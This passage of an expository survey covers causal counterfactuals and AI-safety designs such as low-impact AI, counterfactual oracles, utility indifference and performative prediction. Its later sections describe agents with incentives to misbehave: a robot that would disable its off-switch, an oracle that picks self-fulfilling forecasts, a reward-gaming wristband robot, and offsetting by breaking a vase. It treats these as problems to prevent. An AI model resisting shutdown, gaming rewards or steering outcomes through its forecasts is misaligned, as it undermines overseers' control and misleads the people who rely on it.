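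| Treatment | Everyone has to take it | The algorithm recommends it to everyone | Effect on compliers alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.875 | −0.875 | 1 |
| 2 | −0.625 | −2.125 | −1 |
| 3 | −0.75 | 0 | 0 |

Treatment 2 is the best to impose, treatment 3 is the best to recommend, and treatment 1 is the best for compliers. Recommending treatment 3 beats imposing any single treatment because the patients who ignore the advice switch to a treatment that suits them better. An algorithm that uses only the payoff after each recommendation will find treatment 3, but will not learn which treatment is best for compliers. Kallus argues for measuring regret on the compliers and develops new algorithms for this purpose, since standard ones can fail to learn the best treatment.

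*What Do We Care About in Bandits with Noncompliance?* (Della Penna, 2026) gives a simpler case. Two treatments are equally likely to be right for a patient, and only the clinician can tell which. An algorithm that imposes either treatment on everyone succeeds half the time. One that makes a recommendation but leaves the choice to the clinician always succeeds. Della Penna concludes that the designer must first decide whether the goal is to make good recommendations now or to learn which treatment to impose later. But an algorithm that imposes treatments is limited to a success rate of one half only if it can't observe the clinician's intention. If it could record that intention, it would learn to follow it and succeed every time.

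Crediting each outcome to the treatment the patient took brings confounding back, as in the trial where doctors could only offer a drug. Della Penna and colleagues describe a treatment that lowers everyone's wellbeing by 0.25. Rich patients always take it and would have a wellbeing of 1 without it. Poor patients take it only when advised to and would have a wellbeing of 0 without it. Suppose the groups are equally large and the algorithm recommends the treatment half the time. People who take it then average about 0.42 and people who don't average 0, so the treatment looks beneficial. It still looks beneficial if we count only patients who followed the advice, because those who took it average 0.25 and those who didn't average 0. Comparing all patients by the advice they received gives an average of 0.25 with a recommendation and 0.375 without one, so the algorithm correctly learns not to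 recommend the treatment.

However, ignoring what patients actually took can slow learning, because patients who disregard advice make the options look more alike. For example, if two treatments succeed 60% and 40% of the time and a fifth of patients take the other one, the observed success rates are 56% and 44%. Stirn and Jebara prove that with two options, noncompliance can only weaken the standard guarantee for Thompson sampling. Della Penna and colleagues therefore run all three ways of assigning credit and use another algorithm to learn which works best. In simulations based on a large stroke trial, this saved 9.2 more patients than random treatment did, compared with 7.9 for the best method that ignored compliance.

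The ethical objection is weaker when an artificial agent overrules itself. The agent controls its own actions, so it can form an intention and then do something else without violating anyone's wishes, but it still has to find out what it would have done.

### Can an agent report its inclination without changing it?

The same NIPS reviewer thought it a strong assumption that one can measure an intention before the agent acts. The authors replied that one can simply interrupt any reasoning agent before it carries out its choice. Skalnes (2022), in *Sequential Counterfactual Decision-Making Under Confounded Reward*, imagines a computer in a steering wheel that senses which way the driver is about to turn and can turn the other way. For this to work, the computer must sense the intention accurately, and the road must not change while the computer intervenes.

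The problem is harder with a series of actions. Suppose the computer can also override the turn signal, which the driver uses before steering. Once it has changed the signal, the driver forms her next intention in response to that change. The computer can learn how she wants to steer in the new situation, but it no longer observes how she would have steered if it had left the signal alone. Skalnes can still estimate the results of a policy that overrides both, but leaves open how those results relate to the original counterfactual.

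An agent may change its mind several times while deliberating. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee count only the final choice as the natural inclination. This fits the records of ordinary behaviour, which contain only final choices. But an agent that knows it will be interrupted may not deliberate in the ordinary way. A gambler who has heard that first instincts lose may start by thinking of the other machine. If a quarter of gamblers report the opposite of their original inclination for this reason, going against the report wins 0.75 × 45% + 0.25 × 15% = 37.5% of the time. If half do, it wins 30% of the time, the same as choosing a machine by coin toss.

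Comparing win rates gives a partial check on whether interrupting gamblers to ask their intention changes the intention or the outcome. By the consistency assumption, gamblers who report an intention and are then randomly assigned to the machine they intended to play should win as often as gamblers whom nobody interrupted, which is 15% of the time in the casino. A different rate would suggest that the interruption had an effect, but matching rates would not rule one out, since two changes could cancel out.

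A computer program can separate inclination from decision more cleanly than a person can. Its designers can freeze the part that forms the inclination, log its output, and have another part decide, so that reporting the inclination doesn't change it. If they instead retrained the whole program on its winnings, the first part's output would shift toward the machine it used to avoid, and the old averages would no longer apply. The log is also useful only if the frozen part responds to something that the deciding part cannot use directly. If the deciding part could detect drunkenness and blinking lights, it could pick the better machine in each row of the casino's table and win 45% of the time without using the inclination.

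Even a perfectly accurate report leaves out what would happen if the agent had a different inclination. Suppose Newcomb's predictor reads only the agent's first inclination, with 99% accuracy. An agent inclined to take one box expects $990,000 from doing so and $991,000 from taking both. An agent inclined to take both expects $11,000 from doing so and $10,000 from taking one. The regret decision criterion therefore recommends two-boxing in either case. As with the agent that learned to two-box from its own coin tosses, two-boxing pays only until the predictor finds that the agent's inclination has changed. Similarly, if the casino noticed that customers had begun to go against their instincts, it could swap the payouts, and the customers would go back to winning 15% of the time.

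## Do trained AI systems treat their own actions as interventions?

The gamblers' inclinations were useful evidence because they depended on things the gamblers had not noticed. A model trained to imitate an expert can wrongly treat its own guess as evidence of this kind. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls this a self-delusion, which happens when the model conditions on an action that it should treat as an intervention.

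### Mistaking a guess for knowledge

Suppose one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and each box is equally likely to hold the prize. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the records don't include what the expert knew. They show the expert opening each box half the time and finding the prize every time.

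The model's predictions are accurate as long as the expert chooses the box. When the model chooses instead, it gives each box a 50% chance, picks one at random, say box 1, and adds this choice to its history as if the expert had made it. It then predicts a prize with certainty, although its guess is right only half the time.

Let θ be the box with the prize and a the box opened. Then

P(θ | a) = P(a | θ) · P(θ) / P(a), which is 1 when θ = a

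P(θ | do(a)) = P(θ) = 1/2

Treating the choice of box as an intervention drops the factor P(a | θ), which would otherwise make the choice evidence about where the prize is. That factor belongs in the calculation only if whoever chose the box knew where the prize was. The model also needs the right causal graph. If opening a box made the prize appear in it, certainty of finding the prize there would be correct.

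The model's guess is effectively random and unrelated to where the prize is, so opening the box is a sound experiment. The mistake is to predict the experiment's result from records in which someone else chose a box for a reason.

The error can persist despite contrary evidence. In a second example, an expert plays the best of five slot machines 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. If the model plays machine 3 and wins nothing, the loss should divide the odds that machine 3 is the best, compared with any other machine, by three (25% / 75%). But a model that conditions on its own play also multiplies those odds by six (60% / 10%), so they double after a loss. Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 rounds for each method. When the model conditioned on its own plays, it settled on a wrong machine in two of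 the three runs, once playing it 19 times and winning only 5 rounds in all. When it treated its plays as interventions, it was mostly playing the best machine by the end of every run.

A language model faces the same problem because its own words and the user's words enter its context in the same form. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that makes up a menu item, accepts the customer's correction, and then repeats the mistake. This problem matters less when the conversation already reveals most of what an expert would have known.

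Their remedy is *counterfactual teaching*. During training, the model picks an action, which stays in the history, and the expert then says what they would have done at that point. Training moves the model's prediction toward the expert's answer. Since the earlier actions in these histories are the model's own, it learns not to treat them as signs of hidden knowledge. This method requires an expert to be present throughout, because a recording can't show what would have followed an action the expert didn't take.

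### Learning to experiment by imitation

Recordings of an expert are more useful if the expert is also finding things out. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), Lampinen, Chan and colleagues trained an agent purely to imitate such an expert. Each episode had five variables connected by a new causal graph. The expert set each variable in turn to see what changed, then used the results to maximize a target variable.

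In the training graphs, variable D never affected variable E. In the test graphs, E depended mainly on D, and the agent had to discover this through its own interventions. It earned close to the maximum reward, and its choices matched the best strategy more closely than they matched strategies based on correlations. In a version with ten variables, it learned to test only the five that a cue marked as relevant, even for combinations it had never seen.

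This is compatible with the argument about self-delusion, because the expert's actions in these recordings revealed no hidden knowledge. The expert experimented by a fixed routine and then acted on results that the agent could also see. Lampinen and colleagues also tried confounded data, in which the rewarded object had a unique colour, shape and texture. Agents that had learned to predict explanations mentioning shape later chose objects by shape, and those that had learned to predict explanations about texture chose by texture.

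They also tested Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text. They gave it four examples of experiments to find which feature of an object mattered. The answer was always one of the same two features. Chinchilla could then work out when a third feature mattered, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning. A model trained on text alone can therefore learn something about experimenting, since the text describes people's interventions and their results.

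A model that knows how to experiment may still gather too little evidence. In *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026), language models wrote down which answers they still considered possible as they explored. When several remained, an ordinary model committed to one on 3.2% to 69.1% of turns, depending on the task. After reinforcement learning that used these stated beliefs, the range fell to 0.1%–10.0%.

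### Does competence require a causal model?

Another approach is to ask what an agent must have learned if it performs well. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that keeps making good decisions when someone intervenes on its environment and tells it what the intervention was. They prove that the agent's choices are enough to reconstruct the causal graph and its probabilities for everything that affects the agent's utility. If the agent's decisions are only nearly optimal, the reconstruction is approximate and may miss weak causes.

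The proof uses the point at which the agent switches from one decision to another. Suppose an agent bets on whether a field is wet, and we tell it that someone turned on the sprinkler with probability r and otherwise dried the field. If it switches its bet from "dry" to "wet" when r reaches 62.5%, it is acting as though the sprinkler wets the field 80% of the time, because 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5.

The theorem makes several assumptions:

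- The agent copes with all *local* interventions, which change a variable without reference to the others, and with random mixtures of them.
- Its best decision depends on the environment's probabilities.
- Its decision does not influence the parts of the environment that affect its utility.
- The environment is not one of a negligible set of finely tuned exceptions.

The theorem covers someone who bets on the field but not someone who decides whether to turn on the sprinkler, because of the third assumption. The theorem shows that a robust agent must know how the world responds to interventions, but not that the agent regards its own decisions as interventions. Richens and Everitt also measure performance by the utility of *setting* the decision, so they assume CDT's formula from the start. They expected the third assumption could be relaxed. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026)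 credits Ceriscioli and Mohan with an extension to sequences of decisions that do affect the environment.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a related result for agents whose actions change the world. Their agent can pursue any goal made up of at most n steps, and its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible. From its choices alone, one can estimate the probability P that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

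√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P is 50%, n is 101 and δ is 10%, the estimate is within 7.5 percentage points. The estimate comes from offering the agent a choice between two goals. For example, a robot can turn left first and then have a sticking door open on at most k of its next 100 pushes, or turn right first and then have it open on more than k. If the robot switches from right to left as k rises past about 70, it acts as though a push opens the door about 70% of the time.

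This theorem assumes a finite number of states, all visible to the agent. It also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other and that the transition probabilities never change. Because the agent sees the whole state, no hidden confounder remains, so conditioning on an action gives the same result as intervening. Fixed probabilities also exclude a predictor who responds to the agent's policy. The theorem therefore applies only where the main disputes about action counterfactuals do not arise. Even there, an agent that pursues only immediate goals can be optimal without any model of what its actions do.

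Later work has relaxed some of these conditions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the state or choose actions partly at random, so an agent can't avoid learning about its environment by randomizing. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) argues that no agent can be competent at every goal in a large world. An agent needs an accurate model only of the transitions that matter for what it can do, so its model may be poor for actions it has no use for.

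### When the world responds to the policy

In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues study what happens when an action's results can depend on the agent's whole policy. One of their examples is a self-driving car that chooses between careful and aggressive driving at random each day. Other drivers don't know which it has chosen, so the comparison may favour careful driving. But if thousands of cars are known to be careful, people may cut them off, making careful driving slower and less safe than the experiment suggested. Researchers have already reported drivers bullying cautious cars.

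A learner that estimates a separate value for each action can settle only on a ratifiable policy, so if it explores enough, it can't settle on always one-boxing. Bell and colleagues also prove that a ratifiable policy always exists if the results vary continuously with the policy, but a learner may never reach one. When Death predicts which city the agent will go to, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. An epsilon-greedy learner nearly always takes whichever action currently looks best, so it can't settle on an even mix and never settles on any policy.

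A softmax learner chooses an action more often the higher it estimates the action's value, and this preference strengthens over time. In a variant where the agent gets 5 instead of 0 if it meets Death in Aleppo, the best policy is to go there two-thirds of the time. In simulations, the softmax learner reliably found this policy if its preference strengthened slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues construct a problem with three actions in which such learners almost surely never settle on a policy. In simulations of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with the same policy, where the penalty for losing is ten times the reward for winning, epsilon-greedy learners kept switching between moves in longer and longer cycles.

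An earlier experiment seems to point the other way. In *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*, Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016) found that ordinary learners reached the solution with the highest expected utility in Newcomb's problem. The difference may lie in what the predictor foresees. Bell and colleagues note that if the predictor foresees each action with fixed accuracy and the agent cannot randomize unpredictably, the problem becomes an ordinary one in which rewards depend only on the action. The learner is then in the same position as the agent whose coin the predictor foresaw.

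An agent can instead learn the value of whole policies. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) implements such an agent for simple Newcomb-like problems. The agent considers a set of possible probability distributions and chooses the policy with the best worst-case expected result across them.

### How language models reason about their copies

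Training can also shape which decision theory a language model endorses. In the 2026 experiment *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL*, researchers trained Kimi K2.6 on prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. Each copy gets 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 2 and the other loses 1.

The researchers generated 16 answers to each prompt, scored each answer by its average result against the other 15, and reinforced those that scored above the group's average. Suppose eight answers cooperate and eight defect. A cooperating answer meets seven cooperators and eight defectors, so it averages −1/15 of a point. A defecting answer averages 16/15. Training therefore favours defection, even though each answer would get 1 point if all cooperated and 0 if all defected. If every answer is the same, none scores above average, so training reinforces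 nothing.

Random sampling varies each answer separately, so this grading works like the separate coins in the earlier example of two copies. Comparing whole groups with each other would have favoured cooperation, as the shared coin did.

The training also changed Kimi's answers to abstract questions, making it 3.4 times as likely to call CDT the correct decision theory. The researchers also used DTBench, a set of questions about Newcomb-like problems. According to the research group Epoch AI, it contains 407 questions with correct answers and 130 about attitudes. On the attitude questions, 24 answers changed from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and two changed the other way. The researchers chose an unusually simple setting to make the effect easy to produce, and they don't know how large it would be in ordinary training.

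Without such training, recent models mostly reject CDT. When the researchers asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol which theory is correct, each chose functional decision theory in all 100 samples. Under this theory, proposed by Yudkowsky and Soares, an agent chooses the best output for its decision procedure. In *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, an informal survey from early 2026, all seven models tested took one box in Newcomb's problem, and the six that answered the smoking lesion problem all chose to smoke. Functional decision theory gives both answers, but so do many online discussions that the models may have learned from.

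A change in the stakes casts some doubt on whether the models apply any theory consistently. The survey also tested a version with $1,001 in place of the $1,000,000. Against a predictor who is right 99% of the time, one-boxing is then worth about $991 and two-boxing about $1,010, so EDT and CDT both recommend two boxes. DeepSeek and Kimi switched to two-boxing. Grok calculated nearly the same figures but still took one box. The survey used few samples, and small changes in wording altered the models' stated confidence.

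A model's answers about Newcomb's problem are also weak evidence of how it treats its own actions. A model could explain the do-operator perfectly and still treat the last sentence it wrote as evidence about the world, as if an informed person had written it.

### Can a language model toss its own coin?

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word, and a separate program, the sampler, picks one using pseudorandom numbers. When we ask the model for a coin toss, the sampler picks heads or tails according to the probabilities the model calculated.

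Language models are often bad at choosing at random. *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (2025) mapped how GPT-4o-mini's choices of a number from 1 to 100 changed with temperature, a setting that, when raised, makes the sampler pick unlikely words more often. Newer models still have biases. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) finds that several models simulate a nearly fair coin toss in one language but almost always give the same result in another. Asked for a random whole number from −10 to 10, most favour ±3 and ±7. But most choose the digits of four-digit PINs almost uniformly.

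A biased coin can be a good randomizer if both results are possible and the odds are unrelated to the potential outcomes. Odds that depend on the prompt are a bigger problem. Suppose a model assigns a useless drug by coin toss to 1,000 English-speaking and 1,000 French-speaking patients, and it picks the drug 50% of the time in English and 90% in French. If 80% of the English speakers and 40% of the French speakers recover with or without the drug, the recovery rate is 54% with it (760 of 1,400) and 73% without it (440 of 600). An analyst who assumed the coin was fair would conclude the drug was harmful. Comparing patients within each language would correct this, but other features of a prompt could shift the odds without anyone noticing.

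The sampler can also remove positivity. Some samplers discard the least likely words, so an action the model gives a 5% probability may have no chance of happening.

Several methods make the odds fairer. *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) has the model accept or reject proposed results instead of producing them directly. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) offers another method, but warns that the method is not a cryptographically secure generator. Someone who has the model, its prompt and the sampler's seed can usually predict even a fair toss.

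A model that can use software tools could instead request a number from a secure random number generator. It would have to act on the first number it received, because requesting another whenever the first was unfavorable would let the model influence the choice again.

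## Can a random event outside the agent define the world it is compared with?

An agent that tosses its own coin can spoil the experiment by predicting the toss or by tossing again. Its designers can avoid this by using a chance event that the agent cannot influence. Stuart Armstrong intended his counterfactuals for such outside events, and he and his co-authors used them in three designs. The first compares the world with one in which an AI never started. The second has an AI make forecasts as if nobody will read them. The third stops an AI from trying to influence an event that affects its reward.

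### A world in which the AI never started

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, look for a way to let a powerful AI do a task without changing much else. The signal that starts their AI travels through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. Let X be the event that the signal gets through. The AI maximizes

U = u − μR

where u is its reward for the task, R measures how much the world with X differs from the world without it, and μ sets how much that difference counts. The reward u has an upper limit, so success at the task can't make up for a very large impact.

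To define R, the designers list a huge number of rough measurements, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. Nobody has to take these measurements, because the AI only estimates how likely each combination v is:

R = maxᵥ |P(v | X) − P(v | not X)|

Suppose the list has one entry, the winner of a close election. An AI that rigs the election raises one candidate's chance from 50% to 99%, so R is 0.49. An AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter might swing the election if serving apricots instead of biscuits changes the voter's mood. But nobody could have predicted this, so the candidate's chance stays near 50% and R stays near zero. Armstrong and Levinstein count the breakfast as low impact, since any number of trivial things could have swung the election.

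The maximum is a poor measure when the list is long. Suppose the world without the AI is equally likely to end up in any of a million combinations, and the AI moves it to one of a million others, also equally likely. No probability changes by more than one in a million, so R is tiny, even though none of the original combinations can still occur. Adding up the sizes of the differences would reveal this. Armstrong and Levinstein mention that "softer" measures might also work, and this example is a reason to prefer one.

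A low-impact AI may also be useless, because even the news that it did something could change the world. Armstrong and Levinstein propose exempting the result we want. Suppose the AI recommends one of 1,000 stocks, and if the signal fails, a device picks one at random. A year later we announce whether the pick beat all the others. The AI compares only worlds with the same announcement. It may make a winning pick much more likely than one in 1,000, but otherwise the world must look like one in which somebody got lucky.

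### What else changes when the signal fails

The gas is a good source of independence because it is unrelated to elections or stock prices. Exclusion is harder to satisfy. Armstrong and Levinstein note that if the signal failed, the operators would probably try again. The comparison world would then contain the same AI, started a few minutes later, and even an AI that took over the world would seem to have changed little. They also suggest sealing the AI in a box so that people can't see whether it is running, which serves the same purpose as blinding in a trial.

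The gas must also block the signal often enough that, when the signal fails, the world is probably otherwise normal. If the gas blocks the signal once in a billion attempts, but earthquakes cut the wire once in a million, then a failed signal is a thousand times as likely to be caused by an earthquake, and the AI would be comparing its effects with a world where an earthquake had happened. The designers could make the gas block the signal more often, or have the AI calculate what would follow from an intervention that blocks it. Armstrong and Levinstein mention such causal suppositions as an alternative but use ordinary conditional probability for simplicity.

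Several low-impact AIs can also have a large combined impact. If 1,000 of them each raise the chance of some disaster by 0.05 percentage points, each may pass its own test even though together they raise it by 50 points. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest making each AI indifferent to the others, but call this a patch.

They also make use of the same effect. Suppose we need to aim a laser at an approaching asteroid. One AI calculates the horizontal coordinate and another the vertical one, and each considers only worlds in which the other never started. In those worlds the laser misses, so giving the right coordinate has little impact. In reality both AIs are running, so the laser hits. The method fails if the AIs can see each other, because each must then reason from a premise that its own observations contradict.

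### Forecasts that nobody reads

An oracle, in this literature, is an AI that only answers questions. It can still affect the world if people act on its answers. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing. Publishing a forecast below 50% doesn't change that chance, but a forecast above 50% frightens depositors and raises it to 98%. Forecasts of 5% and 98% would therefore both be accurate. If we penalize the oracle by its squared error, counting a failure as 1 and survival as 0, the average penalty is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 for a forecast of 5% and 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0196 for a forecast of 98%. The oracle gets a lower average penalty by forecasting 98%, because that forecast makes the outcome easier to predict.

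Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a counterfactual oracle to remove this incentive. After the oracle answers, a random event E, called an erasure, occasionally hides the answer from everyone. An automated system then waits for the outcome and scores the answer. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down before anyone reads what it wrote. For a forecast o of some quantity F, its expected reward is

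P(E) · E[S(F, o) | E]

where S is a proper scoring rule, meaning that the average score is highest when the forecast equals the true expectation. Squared error with a minus sign is one example. The oracle can't change P(E), and in an erasure nobody reads o, so o cannot change F either. The best report is therefore E[F | E], the expected outcome when nobody reads the forecast.

Suppose 1% of forecasts are erased, and in those cases the bank fails 5% of the time, whatever the oracle wrote. The average penalty per erasure is 0.0475 for a forecast of 5% and about 0.91 for a forecast of 98%, so the oracle learns to report 5%. But it learns only from erasures. To estimate a 5% rate with a standard error of one percentage point, it needs about 475 erasures, and so must be asked about roughly 47,500 similar banks. Raising the erasure rate to 10% would cut this to 4,750 banks. Either way, people lose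 about 475 forecasts they wanted, so a lower erasure rate delays learning without saving any forecasts.

The bank's 5% happens to remain correct after people read it, but Armstrong and O'Rourke's experiment shows that a forecast can become wrong once it is read. They trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. If people read the forecast, a company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. For a company that would have earned 6, the network learned to forecast 6, and after publication the company earned 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. A forecast of 10.5 would have come true, since 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The network's error fell to zero in erasures, but not when people read the forecast.

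For some questions, it is more useful to predict what would happen if nobody read the answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that someone who asks about future risks wants forecasts that people will then prove wrong. In that paper's version of the oracle, erasures happen only in the model the oracle plans with, so no answers are lost. However, this means there are no real erasures to use in checking whether the model is right about what happens when nobody reads the answer.

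### How well does an erasure isolate the forecast?

In *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, Wei Dai (2019) explains that an erasure means chance has picked this question for training. Paul Christiano's earlier *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* describes a similar method in which people label a random subset of cases after the system has dealt with them. Any case might be chosen, so the training cases resemble the ones in everyday use. Random selection also gives the oracle positivity, because every kind of question has some chance of an erasure.

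Some questions are meaningful in an erasure only if somebody acts without having read the answer. If we ask whether a medical treatment will work, for example, somebody still has to test it. Withholding the answer can also affect the outcome. If depositors know that the oracle usually publishes a forecast about their bank, a missing forecast may alarm them. The erasures would then show what happens when an expected forecast is missing, just as a trial can show what happens to people who know they are in one.

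A second oracle makes the problem worse. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against responding to an erasure by asking another oracle the same question, because the first oracle's forecast would then take the second one's influence into account. Suppose two oracles forecast the same bank's failure, each with an independent 1% chance of erasure, and one published forecast above 50% is enough to start a run. If both forecast about 97%, then when the first forecast is erased, the second is still published 99% of the time and starts a run. The bank fails 98% of the time with a run and 5% without one, so it fails in 0.99 × 98% + 0.01 × 5%, or about 97%, of the first oracle's erasures. Both oracles seem accurate, and neither has a reason to change its forecast.

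A single random event that hides both forecasts would solve this, but the oracles' owners would have to coordinate. If a separate event hides each forecast, both are hidden only once in 10,000 questions, so collecting 475 such cases would take 4.75 million questions.

### Rewards that depend on a random check

Utility indifference uses a similar idea to stop an agent from interfering with its operators. Suppose a robot expects 10 points if it finishes its work and none if someone switches it off. It then has a reason to disable the switch. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) explains that utility indifference gives the robot, when it shuts down, the points it would have expected from continuing. The robot now expects 10 points either way, so it gains nothing by protecting or disabling the switch. But if the added points match only what the robot expects once it has reached a state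 where people can use the switch, it may still prefer to avoid that state.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, describe a robot at a concert that is meant to give wristbands to guests it judges to be over 18, and that later sells drinks. Half the guests are adults, and two-thirds of guests look the right age. A human checks 1% of guests at random. The robot loses a point if it asks for ID or if the human has to correct its decision. It gains a point for serving someone with a wristband and loses one for serving someone without. The robot gives wristbands to everyone, because that earns 0.99 points per guest, while giving them only to guests who look adult earns about 0.50.

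The remedy is to count drinks only when the human has checked the guest, with a point for serving an adult and a penalty for serving a minor. The robot controls neither the guests' ages nor the checks, so extra wristbands no longer earn extra reward. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that the robot then gives wristbands and drinks only to guests it believes are adults. But it must never be certain that a guest went unchecked, because then nothing it served that guest would affect its reward.

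More generally, let Z be an event whose probability the agent can't change, and give the agent a fixed reward c whenever Z happens. Its expected reward is

P(Z) · c + P(not Z) · E[R | not Z]

Only the last factor depends on what the agent does, so the agent acts as if Z were impossible. In the wristband example, Z is "the human does not check", and for the counterfactual oracle, Z is "someone reads the answer".

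Armstrong and O'Rourke call an event *unriggable* if the agent can't change its probability. This is weaker than statistical independence. If power cuts caused an oracle's erasures, the oracle couldn't rig them, but it would learn to forecast what happens to companies during power cuts. An agent has no motive to manipulate an unriggable event, but the comparison is misleading unless the event is also unrelated to the outcome.

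### Varying the forecast instead of hiding it

An erasure reveals what happens without a forecast, but not how the outcome changes as the forecast changes. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, study that question. Write x for what the forecaster knows about a case and ŷ for the published prediction. They want to find

M(x, ŷ) = E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)]

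Most forecasting programs always give the same prediction for the same x. If the program always publishes 6 for the company described above, the records show a profit of 7.8. This fits the true rule, 4.2 + 0.6ŷ, but it also fits a rule under which the profit is 7.8 whatever the prediction. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, data from such a program cannot identify M. Positivity fails because no other prediction ever occurs for that x.

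Randomizing the prediction restores it. If the program publishes 5 or 7 at random, profits average 7.2 after a forecast of 5 and 8.4 after a forecast of 7, so each extra point in the forecast adds 0.6 to the profit. We could then calculate that a forecast of 10.5 would come true, which we could never learn from erasures alone. The noise that some organizations already add to their predictions to protect privacy would serve the same purpose. But a lender that randomized its predictions would be charging people random interest rates, and Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that regulations are currently an obstacle for lenders. Investors who knew that a forecast contained deliberate noise might also respond to it less, so the experiment could underestimate the effect of an ordinary forecast.

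There are two ways to do without randomization, both of which require assumptions about how the causes combine:

- If a lender sorts people into "high risk" and "low risk" at a cutoff, people just above and just below it are nearly alike apart from the label, so a jump in their outcomes shows the label's effect.
- If the prediction depends on x in a more complicated way than the outcome otherwise would, the extra complexity can only have reached the outcome through the prediction.

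In simulations based on US census data, a model that took the published prediction as an input predicted well under a new forecasting program when any of these conditions held. When none did, adding the prediction made the model worse. All of this requires a record of the predictions. *Performative Prediction* (2023) gives the example of a school's early-warning system. If the system works, many pupils predicted to drop out will stay, and anyone who sees only the outcomes may conclude that the system was inaccurate.

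### Baselines without a chance event

Designers can also define the comparison world by an action, such as doing nothing, and use a model to predict the results. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) uses a simulator for this and describes how a poor baseline creates bad incentives. One of these, called offsetting, also affects Armstrong and Levinstein's design. If an AI saves a vase that would otherwise have broken, the world differs from the baseline, and the AI can lower its penalty by breaking the vase.

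"Doing nothing" can also be dangerous. If a self-driving car stops steering, it runs off the road, so a car compared with that baseline is not penalized for crashing. Following the road would be a better default, but the right default differs from task to task. Armstrong and O'Rourke also need a default in another version of the wristband robot, which is rewarded according to whether a guest would have had a wristband if the robot always asked for ID. This version needs no random check, but someone has to choose the default, and the robot needs an accurate model of what would follow from it.

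Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, use abstaining as the default. Before their system releases an answer, it estimates the odds of a specified harm if it answers and if it abstains. It withholds the answer if the increase in odds reaches a set limit. For example, an answer that raises the chance of harm from 1% to 3% roughly triples the odds. They acknowledge that this only makes sense where abstaining is the cautious option, which it would not be for a hurricane warning.

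### Predictors with no stake in the outcome

Bengio and colleagues also want to remove the motive for manipulation. The counterfactual oracle still seeks rewards, though only for unread answers. Their predictor instead learns from a fixed dataset, and the effects of its published answers do not influence that round of training. They formalize this as a symmetry in which swapping two futures that are equally likely given the past must not change how training proceeds. They prove that the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor is small if such predictors are rare to begin with and training does not make them much more common. The result covers a single predictor, and they leave open what happens when several interact.

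A predictor with no stake in the outcome still has to allow for its influence. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests asking it for probabilities on the assumption that its answer has no effect, perhaps because someone deletes it immediately. If that assumption contradicts the training data, the conditional probability is undefined, as it is for an agent that is sure what it will do. Bengio and colleagues instead treat publication as an intervention and look for an answer q that satisfies

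q = Q(y | x, do(publish q))

where Q is the predictor's estimate of the probability of y given x. There may be several solutions, like the bank's 5% and 98%, or none. A separate program then picks what to publish, using criteria that people can inspect.

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives an example in which any single forecast will be wrong. A government imposes social distancing if the forecast chance of many Covid cases is above 50%, and there are many cases exactly when it does not impose distancing. But the predictor can correctly say that there will be many cases without distancing and few with it, because these statements hold whatever it publishes. A dishonest predictor can still influence which policy the government chooses, as *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) points out. If it exaggerates the dangers of one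 policy, the government avoids that policy and never discovers the exaggeration. The paper's solution is to make predictors compete in a zero-sum game.

Accuracy alone is not enough to choose between self-fulfilling answers. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that one can always efficiently find predictions that match the observed frequencies even though they influence the events, but these predictions can be useless for telling one case from another.

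Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, objects both to imagining that nobody reads the answer and to letting the oracle choose among answers that would come true. The first assumption is false for anyone who asks a question and reads the reply. He proposes that the oracle report a range of values by a fixed rule. In simple cases, the range runs from the outcome when the oracle declines to answer to the value reached by repeatedly publishing a forecast and using the result as the next forecast. For the company above, the forecasts would be 6, 7.8, 8.88 and so on towards 10.5, so the oracle would report "6 to 10.5". This assumes that investors' response to a range lies between their responses to the individual values in it.

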